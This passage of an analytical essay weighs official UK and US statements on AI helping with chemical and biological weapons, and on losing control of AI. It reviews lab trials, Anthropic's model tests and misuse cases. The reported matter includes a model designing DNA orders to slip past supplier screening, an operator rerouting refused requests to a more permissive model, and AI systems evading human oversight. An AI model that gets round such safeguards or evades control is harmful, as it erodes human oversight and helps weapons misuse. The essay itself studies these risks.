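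Terrorists, by contrast, have plenty of intent but little capability. The attacks that ODNI considers most likely inside the United States are far less technical, and it expects them to come from lone offenders living in the country. Its examples include the man who killed 15 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 and a 16-year-old from Virginia who rammed a stolen vehicle into a police car and tried to stab the officer. Someone like this would need an enormous amount of uplift to make biological weapons. A group with money, time and a few trained members would need much less, so "terrorist" is too broad a category to be very useful in a judgement about AI.

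### McCallum's speech and answers of October 2026

In his prepared speech on 13 October 2026, McCallum began with misuse that is already happening: cyber attacks, propaganda tailored to individuals, and terrorists using AI to plan attacks. He then turned to AI's potential to "change the stakes" on existing or new bioweapons (CNA also reports this wording). He gave this threat more weight than any other form of misuse, even though it hasn't occurred and the others have, so its severity must count for a lot in his assessment.

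He explained his concern more fully in answers to questions, which LBC quotes. One risk was that AI could give dangerous knowledge to "comparatively low sophistication actors" who do not have it now. He said this risk depended on whether guardrails, the controls developers put on a model so that it refuses or blocks dangerous requests, work as intended. He distinguished it from the risk that AI could generate pathogens nobody has seen before.

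The two risks call for different defences. If AI widens access to known pathogens, more people might attempt an attack, but guardrails on popular models could stop many of them, and doctors may already have tests and treatments. Those might not exist for a new pathogen. The attackers would probably be fewer and more skilled, since turning a computer design into a working weapon is difficult, and a state laboratory is better equipped to do it than an amateur. In the answers LBC quotes, McCallum did not say who he thought might produce a new pathogen.

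Chemical weapons were a minor part of his remarks. In his answers, he mentioned them as one of the kinds of weapon that terrorists have long wanted. His point about dangerous knowledge could apply to them too, but the warning in his prepared speech and his point about new pathogens were both about biological weapons. This emphasis is understandable, because a contagious disease can spread far beyond where it is released, whereas a chemical agent harms people who come into contact with it. The worst biological attack could therefore be much larger than the worst chemical one.

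McCallum gave no likelihood and no time horizon for either risk. The condition about guardrails makes the odds harder still to work out, because two quantities are then unknown: how likely the guardrails are to fail, and how likely an attack is if they do. With invented figures, a 50% chance of failure followed by a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack gives

0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

If the chance of an attack after a failure were 1 in 10 instead, the answer would be 1 in 20. McCallum's sentence is compatible with both answers. In practice, guardrails also fail to different degrees. One model's controls may withstand attempts to get round them while another's do not, and users can often remove the controls from a model they can download and run themselves.

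He did give reasons to trust his judgement. Khanna quotes him as saying that in 30 years at MI5 he had received reports of "untold thousands of threats", that he was not easy to alarm, and that the risks from AI were real. This is a good reason to believe that he is sincere and can tell a serious plot from an idle one. It is less helpful for estimating the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack, because by his own account he has never seen one.

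El Balad also reports that McCallum said the government was taking further steps against biological threats. Ministers could sensibly do that even if the chance of an attack were very small, so outsiders can infer little from their decision about the secret assessments.

### How the statements compare

The weapons section of ODNI's assessment does not present AI as a concern, whereas McCallum's speech connects AI to biological weapons. The two are compatible because ODNI was describing governments over roughly the next year, while McCallum was mostly talking about terrorists, over no particular period. Someone who read only McCallum's remarks on AI might forget that a government, Russia, has used chemical weapons thousands of times since 2022. ODNI does not credit AI with any part in that use.

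It is harder to tell whether official opinion has changed since 2023. That year, the British government expected AI mainly to amplify existing risks. Three years later Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, raised the possibility of entirely new pathogens. AI models had become far more capable by then, which would justify greater concern. But the 2023 judgement covered only the period to 2025, and McCallum gave no end date, so he may have been looking further ahead.

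| Statement | Kind of document | Actors | Period | Stated likelihood of AI-assisted weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, October 2023 | Government paper that included an intelligence assessment | Violent non-state actors | To 2025 | None ("could") |
| DHS, April 2024 | Policy report with recommendations | People at all levels of skill; also accidents in research | No fixed period | None ("could", "may") |
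| ODNI, March 2026, weapons section | Intelligence assessment by all US agencies | States | Mainly the next year | None; AI not mentioned |
| McCallum, October 2026, reported by LBC | Speech and answers to questions | Terrorists, especially those with little skill; no actor named for new pathogens | None given | None ("could", "may"); "not yet realised" |

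## Does the evidence support their judgement on weapons?

British and American officials have often said that AI lowers the barriers to making a chemical or biological weapon, but that nobody has yet carried out an attack with its help. Published research supports the first claim well where the barrier is knowledge, but only weakly where it is laboratory skill. The second claim appears to be true, but chemical and biological attacks were so rare before AI that a few years without an AI-assisted one is weak evidence about the level of danger.

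### Which barriers have researchers measured?

To use one of these weapons, someone has to know what to do, get the materials, have the laboratory skill to work with them, produce enough of the agent and deliver it to victims. The chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the chances of getting through each stage, given success at the ones before:

P(success) = knowledge × materials × skill × production × delivery

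With invented chances of 50%, 20%, 10%, 20% and 20% for the five stages, an attempt succeeds 0.04% of the time, or 1 in 2,500. If a chatbot raises the first figure to 90%, the chance of success rises to 0.072%, or about 1 in 1,400. Someone could truthfully report either that AI has nearly doubled the risk or that an attempt would still almost certainly fail. Small improvements matter more if AI makes them at every stage. Multiplying each of the five chances by 1.4 would make success about 5.4 times as likely.

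The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* points out that AI may well help more at some stages than at others. Most studies test knowledge, because written tests are cheap and safe. On one virology test that includes images, experts averaged 0.22 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, according to the system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards) that Anthropic released in June 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that models had overtaken PhD-level scientists at solving written laboratory problems.

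Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, disagrees with sceptics who used to object that anyone could find the same facts with a search engine. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* he contrasts typing a question and getting everything in one answer with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". This seems right for a beginner, who often doesn't know which pieces to look for.

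*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on laboratory skill. This randomised trial tested whether large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, help beginners do practical work. For production and delivery, researchers have assessed only written plans, because making and releasing a weapon to test whether AI helps would be unethical and illegal.

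| Stage | What published studies have tested | What they have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Models' answers to written questions, and people's answers with and without a model | Whether an attacker could act on the answers |
| Materials | Plans on paper, and computer tests of getting past DNA suppliers' checks | Whether AI helps anyone obtain materials in practice |
| Laboratory skill | Novices' work with harmless materials | Skilled people's work, and the effect of 2026 models |
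| Production | Plans on paper | Whether AI helps anyone carry them out |
| Delivery | Plans on paper | Whether AI helps anyone carry them out |

### The trial with 153 novices

Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use a chatbot. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

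The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The researchers decided in advance that their main measure would be completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

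The AI group did better on some other measures. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (80% against 62.5%) and met the standard, though when researchers test several tasks, one may pass by luck. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step.

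Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI somewhat reducing a novice's chances or more than doubling them. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was about 85%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

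The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents for assembling DNA. Beginners have trouble spotting such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

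### Why the result doesn't settle the matter

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, given the low rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would be a rise from 6.6% to about 12.4%. A government would want to know about a change of that size.

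The models are also out of date. The participants used systems from mid-2025, and Anthropic alone has released several more capable ones since. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because users will become more skilled at getting help from models and developers will connect models to better tools.

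Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a terrorist. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. Nobody had to hide from the police or handle a dangerous pathogen. But a terrorist could spend years on a project instead of eight weeks of half-days, and could recruit someone with training. It is hard to say which of these differences matters most.

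The trial is still good evidence against one strong claim, that the chatbots of 2025 could turn an ordinary beginner into a competent virologist within a couple of months. It also shows how misleading written tests can be. In another 2026 study, Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology questions as novices without it. An agency that relied on a result like that would probably have overestimated the practical uplift.

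Hong and colleagues work at Active Site, a research organisation, and received money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up. The forum and another funder each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, which approved publication. An industry body might well welcome a finding of little uplift. But the team registered its plan beforehand, and the assessors and analysts did not know who had used AI, which made the main result hard to bias.

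### What Anthropic found when it tested Mythos 5

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind of weapon.

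The company treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, although it found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes. It judged that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. It rated the overall risk of a catastrophe from new weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model.

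These are serious findings, but the trials behind them were small. In a chemical trial, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. In a biological trial, five teams of three wrote plans for a catastrophic attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the most at delivery and the least at acquisition and production. Every plan had critical gaps. For the CB-1 threshold, Anthropic also relied on written and computer-based tests. One tested whether Mythos 5 could design DNA orders that would get past suppliers' checks, and the model had some success for two of ten pathogens.

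The strongest sign that the model might replace experts came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the plant disease specialists' advantage. But every team had the model, so the exercise could not show how large that advantage would have been without it. Even if the biologists' training made no difference, the general biologists would take the top two places by chance one time in five.

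The testers also found weaknesses that would matter a great deal to an attacker. Mythos 5 made arithmetic errors, invented citations and data, and presented guesses as confidently as facts. It recovered poorly when someone pointed out a mistake. Outside testers from Deloitte noticed that it often detected a scientific flaw in a request but carried it out anyway.

Anthropic has judged later models similarly. It treated Opus 5, released in July, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and in September it came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". It judged that Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gives limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

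Anthropic's CB-1 verdicts reflect its belief that its models could significantly help people with basic training, but in their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found at most a modest benefit to novices. Both could be right, because the 2026 models are better than the 2025 models used in the trial. But Anthropic's evidence for CB-1 comes from written tasks and experts' opinions, and the same kinds of evidence made the 2025 models look more useful than they turned out to be in the laboratory. Applying the safeguards anyway is a sensible precaution, but that doesn't mean an intelligence agency should record the uplift as an established fact.

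Outsiders have had little chance to check these judgements. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the published evidence, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises the method. Anthropic may have consulted fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons. It also disclosed no outside assessment of these risks, though it had given third parties a version of the model to test for other risks. The reviewers estimate that human participants in one design task had two to ten times the resources allowed to the model, which could have made the model look weaker than it is.

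### Five cases of suspect research

Real users provide a different kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude, the company's family of models, in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and said it did not claim that the scientists intended harm.

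In the first case, a platform gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. One request was for help with a grant application to study changes that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application named civilian researchers, but they were to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic's filters blocked the request, and the company banned the accounts. The platform's operator returned within days and, when Claude refused a request, sent it to another company's more permissive model.

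In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on stronger models limited the researcher to two weak ones, and Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical. In the third, a reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application concerned the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and the filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

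The last two cases were state-supported projects on venoms and toxins, with largely medical aims. One researcher told Claude to keep the agents' identity vague in progress reports. The filters mostly allowed this work too, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons.

The cases show that skilled people in state-linked laboratories want these models enough to evade controls, but not that anyone is building a weapon. Anthropic does not regard them as evidence that an attack is imminent. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A scientist might use a covert reseller because there is no legal way to buy the service.

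It is also unclear how much difference Claude made. Virologists could already write grant applications without chatbots, and saving a few days on paperwork is a small gain in a project that lasts years. We can't tell from these cases whether novices are getting dangerous help either, because Anthropic chose the cases as notable examples, not as a sample of its users.

Anthropic could benefit from either a low or a high estimate of the danger. A low estimate makes it easier to release a model, while a high one makes the model look more capable and supports the case for selling its strongest biological abilities only to approved customers. The company was also planning a public share offering when it published the five cases, according to WDBO, an American radio station. These interests are a reason to have someone else examine the cases, but not to dismiss them, since the cases include failures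 of Anthropic's own controls.

Governments and developers can also rely on each other's assessments. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence assessment of March 2026 on state weapons programmes and adds that frontier models could accelerate them. The agencies had not linked AI to those programmes. If an agency later repeats Anthropic's view, readers may think two independent sources agree, even though both statements are based on one company's tests.

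### Aum Shinrikyo and the base rate

Terrorists and other non-state groups have repeatedly attempted biological attacks, but "with limited success", according to Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* The best-known example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo underground in 1995. It had thousands of followers, a great deal of money and members with scientific training. In the early 1990s it tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but the anthrax was a harmless strain, and nobody is known to have died in these attacks.

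The sect had more success with chemical weapons. It killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto in 1994, and its attack in Tokyo the next year killed more than a dozen and injured thousands. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, and several colleagues later interviewed former members. They concluded that the sect's experience suggests, but does not prove, that terrorists will generally find chemical weapons easier to make than biological ones. Speaking of "CBRN" as a single threat hides this difference.

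People draw opposite lessons about AI from Aum's failure in biology. Some argue that knowledge was never the main obstacle, since a group with trained scientists and plenty of money still failed. Others argue that the sect made basic mistakes a good adviser would have caught, and that a chatbot might have been that adviser when the sect could hardly ask outside experts for help. But an assistant that identifies a flaw and continues anyway, as Deloitte's testers saw Mythos 5 do, might not have helped.

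The wider record contains very few attacks, so it can rule out only high probabilities. Suppose no terrorist has caused mass deaths with a biological weapon in 50 years. The statistical rule illustrated earlier with the Canadian forecasts then puts the annual chance below about 6% (3 divided by 50), with 95% confidence. The true figure could be 5% or 1 in 10,000. The record also comes almost entirely from a period before capable AI, so it is only a starting point for an estimate.

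The quiet years since chatbots became popular add little. If the annual chance of such an attack was 1% before and AI had no effect, the chance of seeing no attack in three years would be

0.99³ ≈ 97%

If AI had tripled the annual chance to 3%, it would be

0.97³ ≈ 91%

These two figures are so close that three years without an attack hardly favour one possibility over the other.

### Novices or skilled teams?

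Many warnings, including McCallum's, emphasise the danger from people with little skill. Some specialists, such as Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, worry more about skilled teams and states. The two sides could agree about every test result described so far and still disagree about where governments should direct their effort.

Richard Moulange, another biosecurity specialist, also thinks that novices have received too much attention. In *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, he attributes this partly to undergraduates being cheap and plentiful test subjects. Most studies of novices have found that AI gives them little meaningful help, whereas Anthropic's studies of people with PhDs found rising uplift through 2025, and its Opus 4.5 came close to a threshold the company had set in advance. Anthropic's studies tested only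 planning, however, and no published trial has compared skilled people's laboratory work with and without AI. Anthropic also reports less uplift from some earlier models than Moulange does. He sees meaningful uplift from Opus 4, but Anthropic's September report put it well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research.

Moulange's argument relies on an S-shaped curve that relates skill to the chance of success. A little help raises that chance most in the middle of the curve, because beginners would still almost certainly fail and experts hardly need the help. If AI doubled everyone's odds, a novice's chance would rise from 0.1% to about 0.2%, a fairly skilled team's from 50% to 67%, and an established weapons programme's from 99% to 99.5%.

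This is a good argument about individuals, but the total danger also depends on how many people try. On these invented figures, AI would add about one successful attack for every 1,000 novices who tried, and about one for every six skilled teams. If there are far more than 1,000 determined novices for every six skilled teams, AI adds more danger through novices. There is little public evidence on how many there are of either. Most people who want to kill at random choose much simpler methods, as lone offenders did in the recent American attacks.

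The two sides also differ over tacit knowledge. If people can only learn laboratory technique by working beside someone who has it, novices will remain stuck however good chatbots become. The trial partly supports each side. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, though Hong and colleagues had expected this to be one of the harder skills to learn alone. But far fewer people than expected managed to assemble the DNA or produce the virus.

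States are a separate problem from skilled terrorists. They have the most to gain from help with new weapons, the danger that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers, but they also have reasons for restraint. Hiebert cites the view that biological weapons are too unwieldy and imprecise to attract states. If that is right, giving a state's scientists a lot of help might improve their weapons research without making an attack much more likely.

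The disagreement matters in practice because novices and skilled users call for different defences. Filters that refuse obvious requests may stop a novice, but they work badly against a trained researcher whose questions look like ordinary science, as three of Anthropic's five cases show. To deal with skilled users, a developer has to know who they are and where they work. Checking this takes up legitimate scientists' time and reduces their privacy, and it fails if the user can switch to a model with weaker controls.

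### What evidence would decide it?

A larger trial with current models would help most with the question about novices. By a standard formula, researchers would need roughly 310 people in each group, about four times as many as in the 2025 trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6% to 12.4%. The trial should include people with a few years of training as well as beginners, and give participants more than eight weeks. A much larger gain from AI among the experienced group than among beginners would strengthen Lentzos and Moulange's case. If beginners with AI finished the core tasks at several times the rate of those without it, the concern about novices would look much better founded.

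Outside experts could test the developers' claims more quickly. They would need access to the unpublished results and to versions of the models without safeguards, and they should be free to publish conclusions the developers dislike. SecureBio has already reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. The AI Security Institute is well placed to do the same for British officials, since it doesn't sell models.

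Trials cannot measure how many people would attempt an attack. Only police and intelligence agencies are likely to have good evidence of this, from the devices of people they arrest and from sources inside violent groups. Evidence of failed and abandoned attempts would be especially useful, because there should be many more of them than successful attacks. Without describing methods, an agency could publish how many plotters had asked AI for help with such weapons over a given period, how much training they had and at which stage they gave up. A steady rise in the number who got past asking questions would be a better warning than another high score by an AI model on a virology test.

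## What have agencies said about losing control of AI?

British and American agencies have said much less about loss of control than about weapons, usually no more than a few sentences in a document or speech about something else. In their best-known statements, they don't use either country's yardstick to say how likely it is. Some of the sentences journalists quote are largely about how far people should let machines make decisions in war, which is a different problem.

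### Two meanings of "human control"

Officials use the term "human control" when discussing both delegation, where people let an AI system choose targets or make other important decisions, and loss of control, where people cannot readily regain control of the system.

One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the people responsible could stop the system. Suppose an air force lets a drone pick its own targets, and the drone fires on a bus because its software mistook the bus for an army truck. The air force delegated a decision it should have kept, but it can still recall the drone and ground the rest of the fleet. If the drone doesn't respond to the recall signal and nobody has another way to stop it, the air force has lost control of it.

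The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. A government can do a lot to limit delegation through law and military orders, for example by requiring an officer to approve every strike. Orders don't help if a system doesn't follow them, so engineers also have to work on alignment and on limiting what the system can access.

An organisation can also lose control by delegating decisions to AI, even if the AI doesn't resist. If it hands over thousands of decisions a day for ten years, the staff who used to make them will leave, and the organisation may then be unable to take the decisions back quickly.

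### *Global Trends 2040* and the British papers of 2023

The National Intelligence Council mentioned loss of control in 2021, in *Global Trends 2040*, the seventh in a series of long-range reports it had published every four years since 1997. The council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* says the report covers the next two decades and is meant to help people prepare for a range of possible futures, not to predict a specific one. The report gives the council's own view, which the other agencies had not formally agreed to.

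The council briefly discusses existential risks, which it describes as threats that could damage life on a global scale. It lists "runaway AI" with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war, and calls such events low-probability and high-impact. The council doesn't define runaway AI, but the term most naturally means a system that people can no longer stop, which would be a loss of control.

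"Low-probability" isn't a yardstick term or a specific judgement about AI. The council applied it to the whole list, including nuclear war and nanotechnology weapons, which few people would give the same odds. The council wrote before chatbots became popular, and it has not published an updated edition, because in 2025 ODNI closed the group responsible for the series.

The UK government discussed the subject at greater length in October 2023. Alongside its paper on generative AI, which included the intelligence agencies' assessment, it published two documents that were not intelligence assessments: a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, and a study of future risks by the Government Office for Science.

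In the discussion paper, officials described two ways in which people might lose control of AI. Under economic and geopolitical pressure, people might increasingly hand over important decisions to AI until they struggle to take them back. Advanced AI systems might also try to increase their own influence and reduce human control, though officials noted that experts dispute this.

The Government Office for Science found too little evidence to rule out that future AI systems, if misaligned or poorly controlled, could threaten humanity's existence. It added that many experts thought this very unlikely and saw few plausible ways for it to happen. The office reported the experts' opinion without adopting it, and its own finding is compatible with almost any probability.

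### McCallum's speeches of 2025 and 2026

McCallum (2025), in *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, discussed AI near the end of his annual speech, after terrorism, Russia, Iran and China. He began with misuse that was already happening and with MI5's own use of AI, such as searching suspects' messages for a phrase that reveals an assassination plot. He then turned to autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". This clearly describes loss of control, since "evade" implies that people did not choose to leave the system in charge.

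McCallum called these "potential future risks" and said that MI5 needed to "scope out" the risks. He didn't estimate how likely they were, which is unsurprising since MI5 was still working out what they involved. The closest he came to a timeframe was saying that MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute should be thinking now about what defending the country might require "in the years ahead".

He did say that it would be "reckless to ignore" AI's potential to cause harm, but that doesn't imply the harm is likely. Most people would call it reckless to ignore a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dam collapsing above a town.

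McCallum returned to the subject in October 2026. LBC quotes him as saying that, beyond misuse, AI itself poses potential risks, which people in the field call "the alignment problem". He said that people have never had to deal with "an actor which is smarter than we are", and that this "genuinely novel" problem deserved serious attention, including in MI5. CNA also reports the remark about a smarter actor. Neither outlet quotes him giving a likelihood or a date.

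Like his phrase "not yet realised", the remark describes only the past. It is also less specific than the 2025 passage, in which McCallum spoke of AI evading human control. In the 2026 passages that LBC quotes, he mentioned only a possible cause of that outcome, and a system could be much smarter than its users and still do what they ask.

Khanna adds that McCallum said "These risks are real" and that the intelligence agencies were working with the AI Security Institute to address them. McCallum may have been referring only to misuse, rather than to loss of control. In Khanna's account, the quote comes straight after the warning about bioweapons, and McCallum went on to talk about keeping a "capability edge against those who mean the UK harm", which is a response to terrorists and hostile states.

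MI5 may have become more worried between the two speeches, but McCallum did not say that it had raised its estimate. AI agents had broken into several outside systems in the meantime. McCallum spoke of future risks in 2025, and the word "future" does not appear in the passage LBC quotes from 2026, though speechwriters vary their wording for many reasons. The Independent had already reported in 2025 that British spies had begun looking at the risk, so the work was not new in 2026.

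The AI Security Institute's November 2026 letter to Burnham was also about loss of control, but it was advice from a research organisation, not an intelligence assessment.

### The American assessment and Gabbard's testimony

ODNI's March 2026 assessment has about a page on AI, including two sentences on human control. In the first, after describing worldwide interest in generative AI, ODNI writes that it is essential for humans to "maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". "How AI is used" refers to people's choices, including what they delegate. "Control of the machines" could refer to delegation or loss of control, and the surrounding text doesn't make clear which, because ODNI moves straight on to American leadership in AI.

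The other sentence follows a list of military and intelligence uses, including choosing targets, designing weapons, running cyber operations, making uncrewed vehicles more autonomous and analysing large datasets. ODNI writes that "these applications" carry risks, and that careful engineering must reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys them widely. In context, this is mostly about delegation. The obvious worry is that a targeting system will act by itself when a commander should have decided, but the wording also covers a weapon that nobody could recall.

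Both sentences are about what people ought to do. They are not testable judgements, because ODNI does not say what might happen, how likely it is or by when.

In her written statement presenting the assessment to Congress, Gabbard (2026) goes further, adding that humans must stay in control of machines that may "autonomously violate the interests of the American people" and do so "across all domains". She used the same words before the Senate and House intelligence committees on 18 and 19 March, according to ODNI's transcripts, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* and *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*.

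A machine that acts by itself against people's interests is closer to loss of control than anything in the AI section of the assessment. But Gabbard may have meant weapons. Military officers use "domains" for land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and a few sentences later she was talking about threats on the battlefield. An enemy drone that attacks Americans by itself would act against their interests while doing what the enemy wants. The fairest reading is that her sentence covers both delegation and loss of control without distinguishing them.

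It is also slightly unclear whether the sentence about human control is an agency assessment. Gabbard told both committees that she was conveying the agencies' assessment and not her personal views. In the Senate, she said "the IC assesses" (IC stands for the intelligence community) when claiming that AI is changing the threat landscape, but not in the sentence about human control. That is reasonable, because "it will be critical to ensure" introduces a recommendation, and agencies assess what is happening or may happen. She did give a probability for a different danger, saying that AI will "likely" (a 55–80% chance) accelerate cyber threats.

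CIA director John Ratcliffe likened advanced AI to nuclear weapons at a technology conference on 30 June 2026, according to the Vietnamese regional newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh. Its article, *Giám đốc CIA ví AI tiên tiến như “vũ khí hạt nhân”*, draws partly on the news agency AFP. Ratcliffe was concerned that rivals were developing AI quickly and trying to steal American advances. That concern doesn't depend on AI systems disobeying their owners, so his speech should not count as a warning about loss of control.

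| Statement | Kind of document | Meaning | Period | Stated likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Trends 2040*, 2021 | Long-range study by the National Intelligence Council | Loss of control ("runaway AI") | About 20 years | "Low-probability", for a list of four risks |
| UK papers on frontier AI, October 2023 | Government discussion paper and study | Both | None given for this risk | None of the government's own; many experts thought an existential threat very unlikely |
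| McCallum, October 2025 | Speech | Loss of control | "The years ahead" | None ("may") |
| ODNI, March 2026 | Intelligence assessment by all US agencies | Mostly delegation | Mainly the next year | None |
| Gabbard, March 2026 | Testimony to Congress | Both | None given | None ("may") |
| McCallum, October 2026, reported by LBC | Speech | Loss of control | None given | None |
| AI Security Institute, November 2026 | Advice to the prime minister | Loss of control | None given | None ("could") |

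### Do the agencies think AI only magnifies existing threats?

Klippenstein argues that people should take the agencies' brevity seriously. He quotes ODNI's two sentences on human control and one from its foreword, which says that emerging technologies such as AI will probably significantly affect national security. He writes that these three sentences are the "sum total" of what eighteen agencies say about the dangers of AI, and that none mentions extinction, superintelligence or a machine uprising. He concludes that the agencies see AI as magnifying existing threats, and he thinks they are basically right.

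Klippenstein trusts the agencies more than others in the debate partly because the others have commercial interests. Leading developers that rent out access to their models might gain from licensing rules that only large companies could afford. Some prominent critics of extinction warnings favour models that anyone can download, which the same rules would hurt. Klippenstein admits that intelligence agencies have interests too, but they do not sell AI models.

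His argument has some support in the documents. ODNI gives more of its AI section to military uses, advanced chips and competition with China than to human control. When Gabbard gave Congress a probability, it was for AI making existing cyber threats worse. Klippenstein also cites the Department of Homeland Security's threat assessment of October 2024, which describes AI as "adding layers of complexity" to existing threats. By his count it names five problems:

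- disinformation and election interference
- cyber operations and financial crime
- extremism and radicalisation
- the spread of chemical and biological knowledge
- attempts to break AI's safety controls or poison its training data.

None of the five is loss of control, and even the last requires a human to tamper with the system. However, the department's assessment was almost two years old when Klippenstein cited it, and developers had released much more capable and autonomous systems by then.

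His list of ODNI's sentences also omits one from the start of its technology section, where ODNI writes that AI and quantum information science "open up new risks" across domestic and national security interests. ODNI doesn't say what the new risks are, so the sentence is not evidence that the agencies expect to lose control of AI. But it seems to conflict with the claim that they think AI "simply" magnifies old threats.

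Even the sentences he quotes only partly fit his reading. Armed forces used automated weapons long before modern AI, so delegation is an old problem that AI makes worse. But if by loss of control ODNI meant that people might be unable to stop a machine that acts against them, it is hard to name an existing threat that AI would be magnifying.

Klippenstein describes the weight the agencies gave AI more accurately than Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), which gives the opposite impression by calling AI "a major subtheme" of the same assessment. AI comes up in several places, including the foreword and the section on future warfare, but ODNI leaves it off its list of top concerns for the US homeland.

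Klippenstein also cites RAND (2024) in support, a study of global catastrophic risks that considers AI alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. RAND is a research organisation with close links to the Pentagon, not an intelligence agency. The study describes AI as adding "entropy and chaos to already-wicked problems", and says this does not require superintelligent AI. Klippenstein takes this to mean that AI is "merely" a source of chaos, but "merely" is his word. If anything, the passage he quotes counts against his reading, because it suggests that AI could do serious damage well before it became superintelligent, and it doesn't suggest that superintelligent AI would be safe.

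Klippenstein also cites a companion study in which RAND researchers identified three plausible ways AI might cause human extinction: engineered pathogens, geo-engineering and nuclear war. He stresses that each faces major physical and operational obstacles. This is a useful check on claims about extinction, but a loss of control could be very serious without threatening humanity's survival. For example, a system could escape its operators and disrupt hospitals for a month.

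### What the one-year focus explains

ODNI's assessment deals mainly with the next year, so if the agencies thought people might lose control of AI ten years from now, they would have little reason to discuss it there.

*Global Trends 2040* gives this explanation some support. The National Intelligence Council wrote it and also led the work on the 2026 assessment. The council listed runaway AI among the existential risks in the earlier report, which looks two decades ahead, but not in the 2026 assessment, which looks mainly one year ahead. The comparison is imperfect because five years, a change of government and a good deal of AI research separate the two documents, and the other agencies had a larger part in the 2026 one.

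But the one-year focus can't be the whole explanation, because ODNI sometimes looks further ahead. It projects that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States will grow from about 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. It also discusses a quantum computer powerful enough to break current encryption. No country has built one, and ODNI gives no date for it, but it explains what such a machine would do and why governments want new encryption before it arrives.

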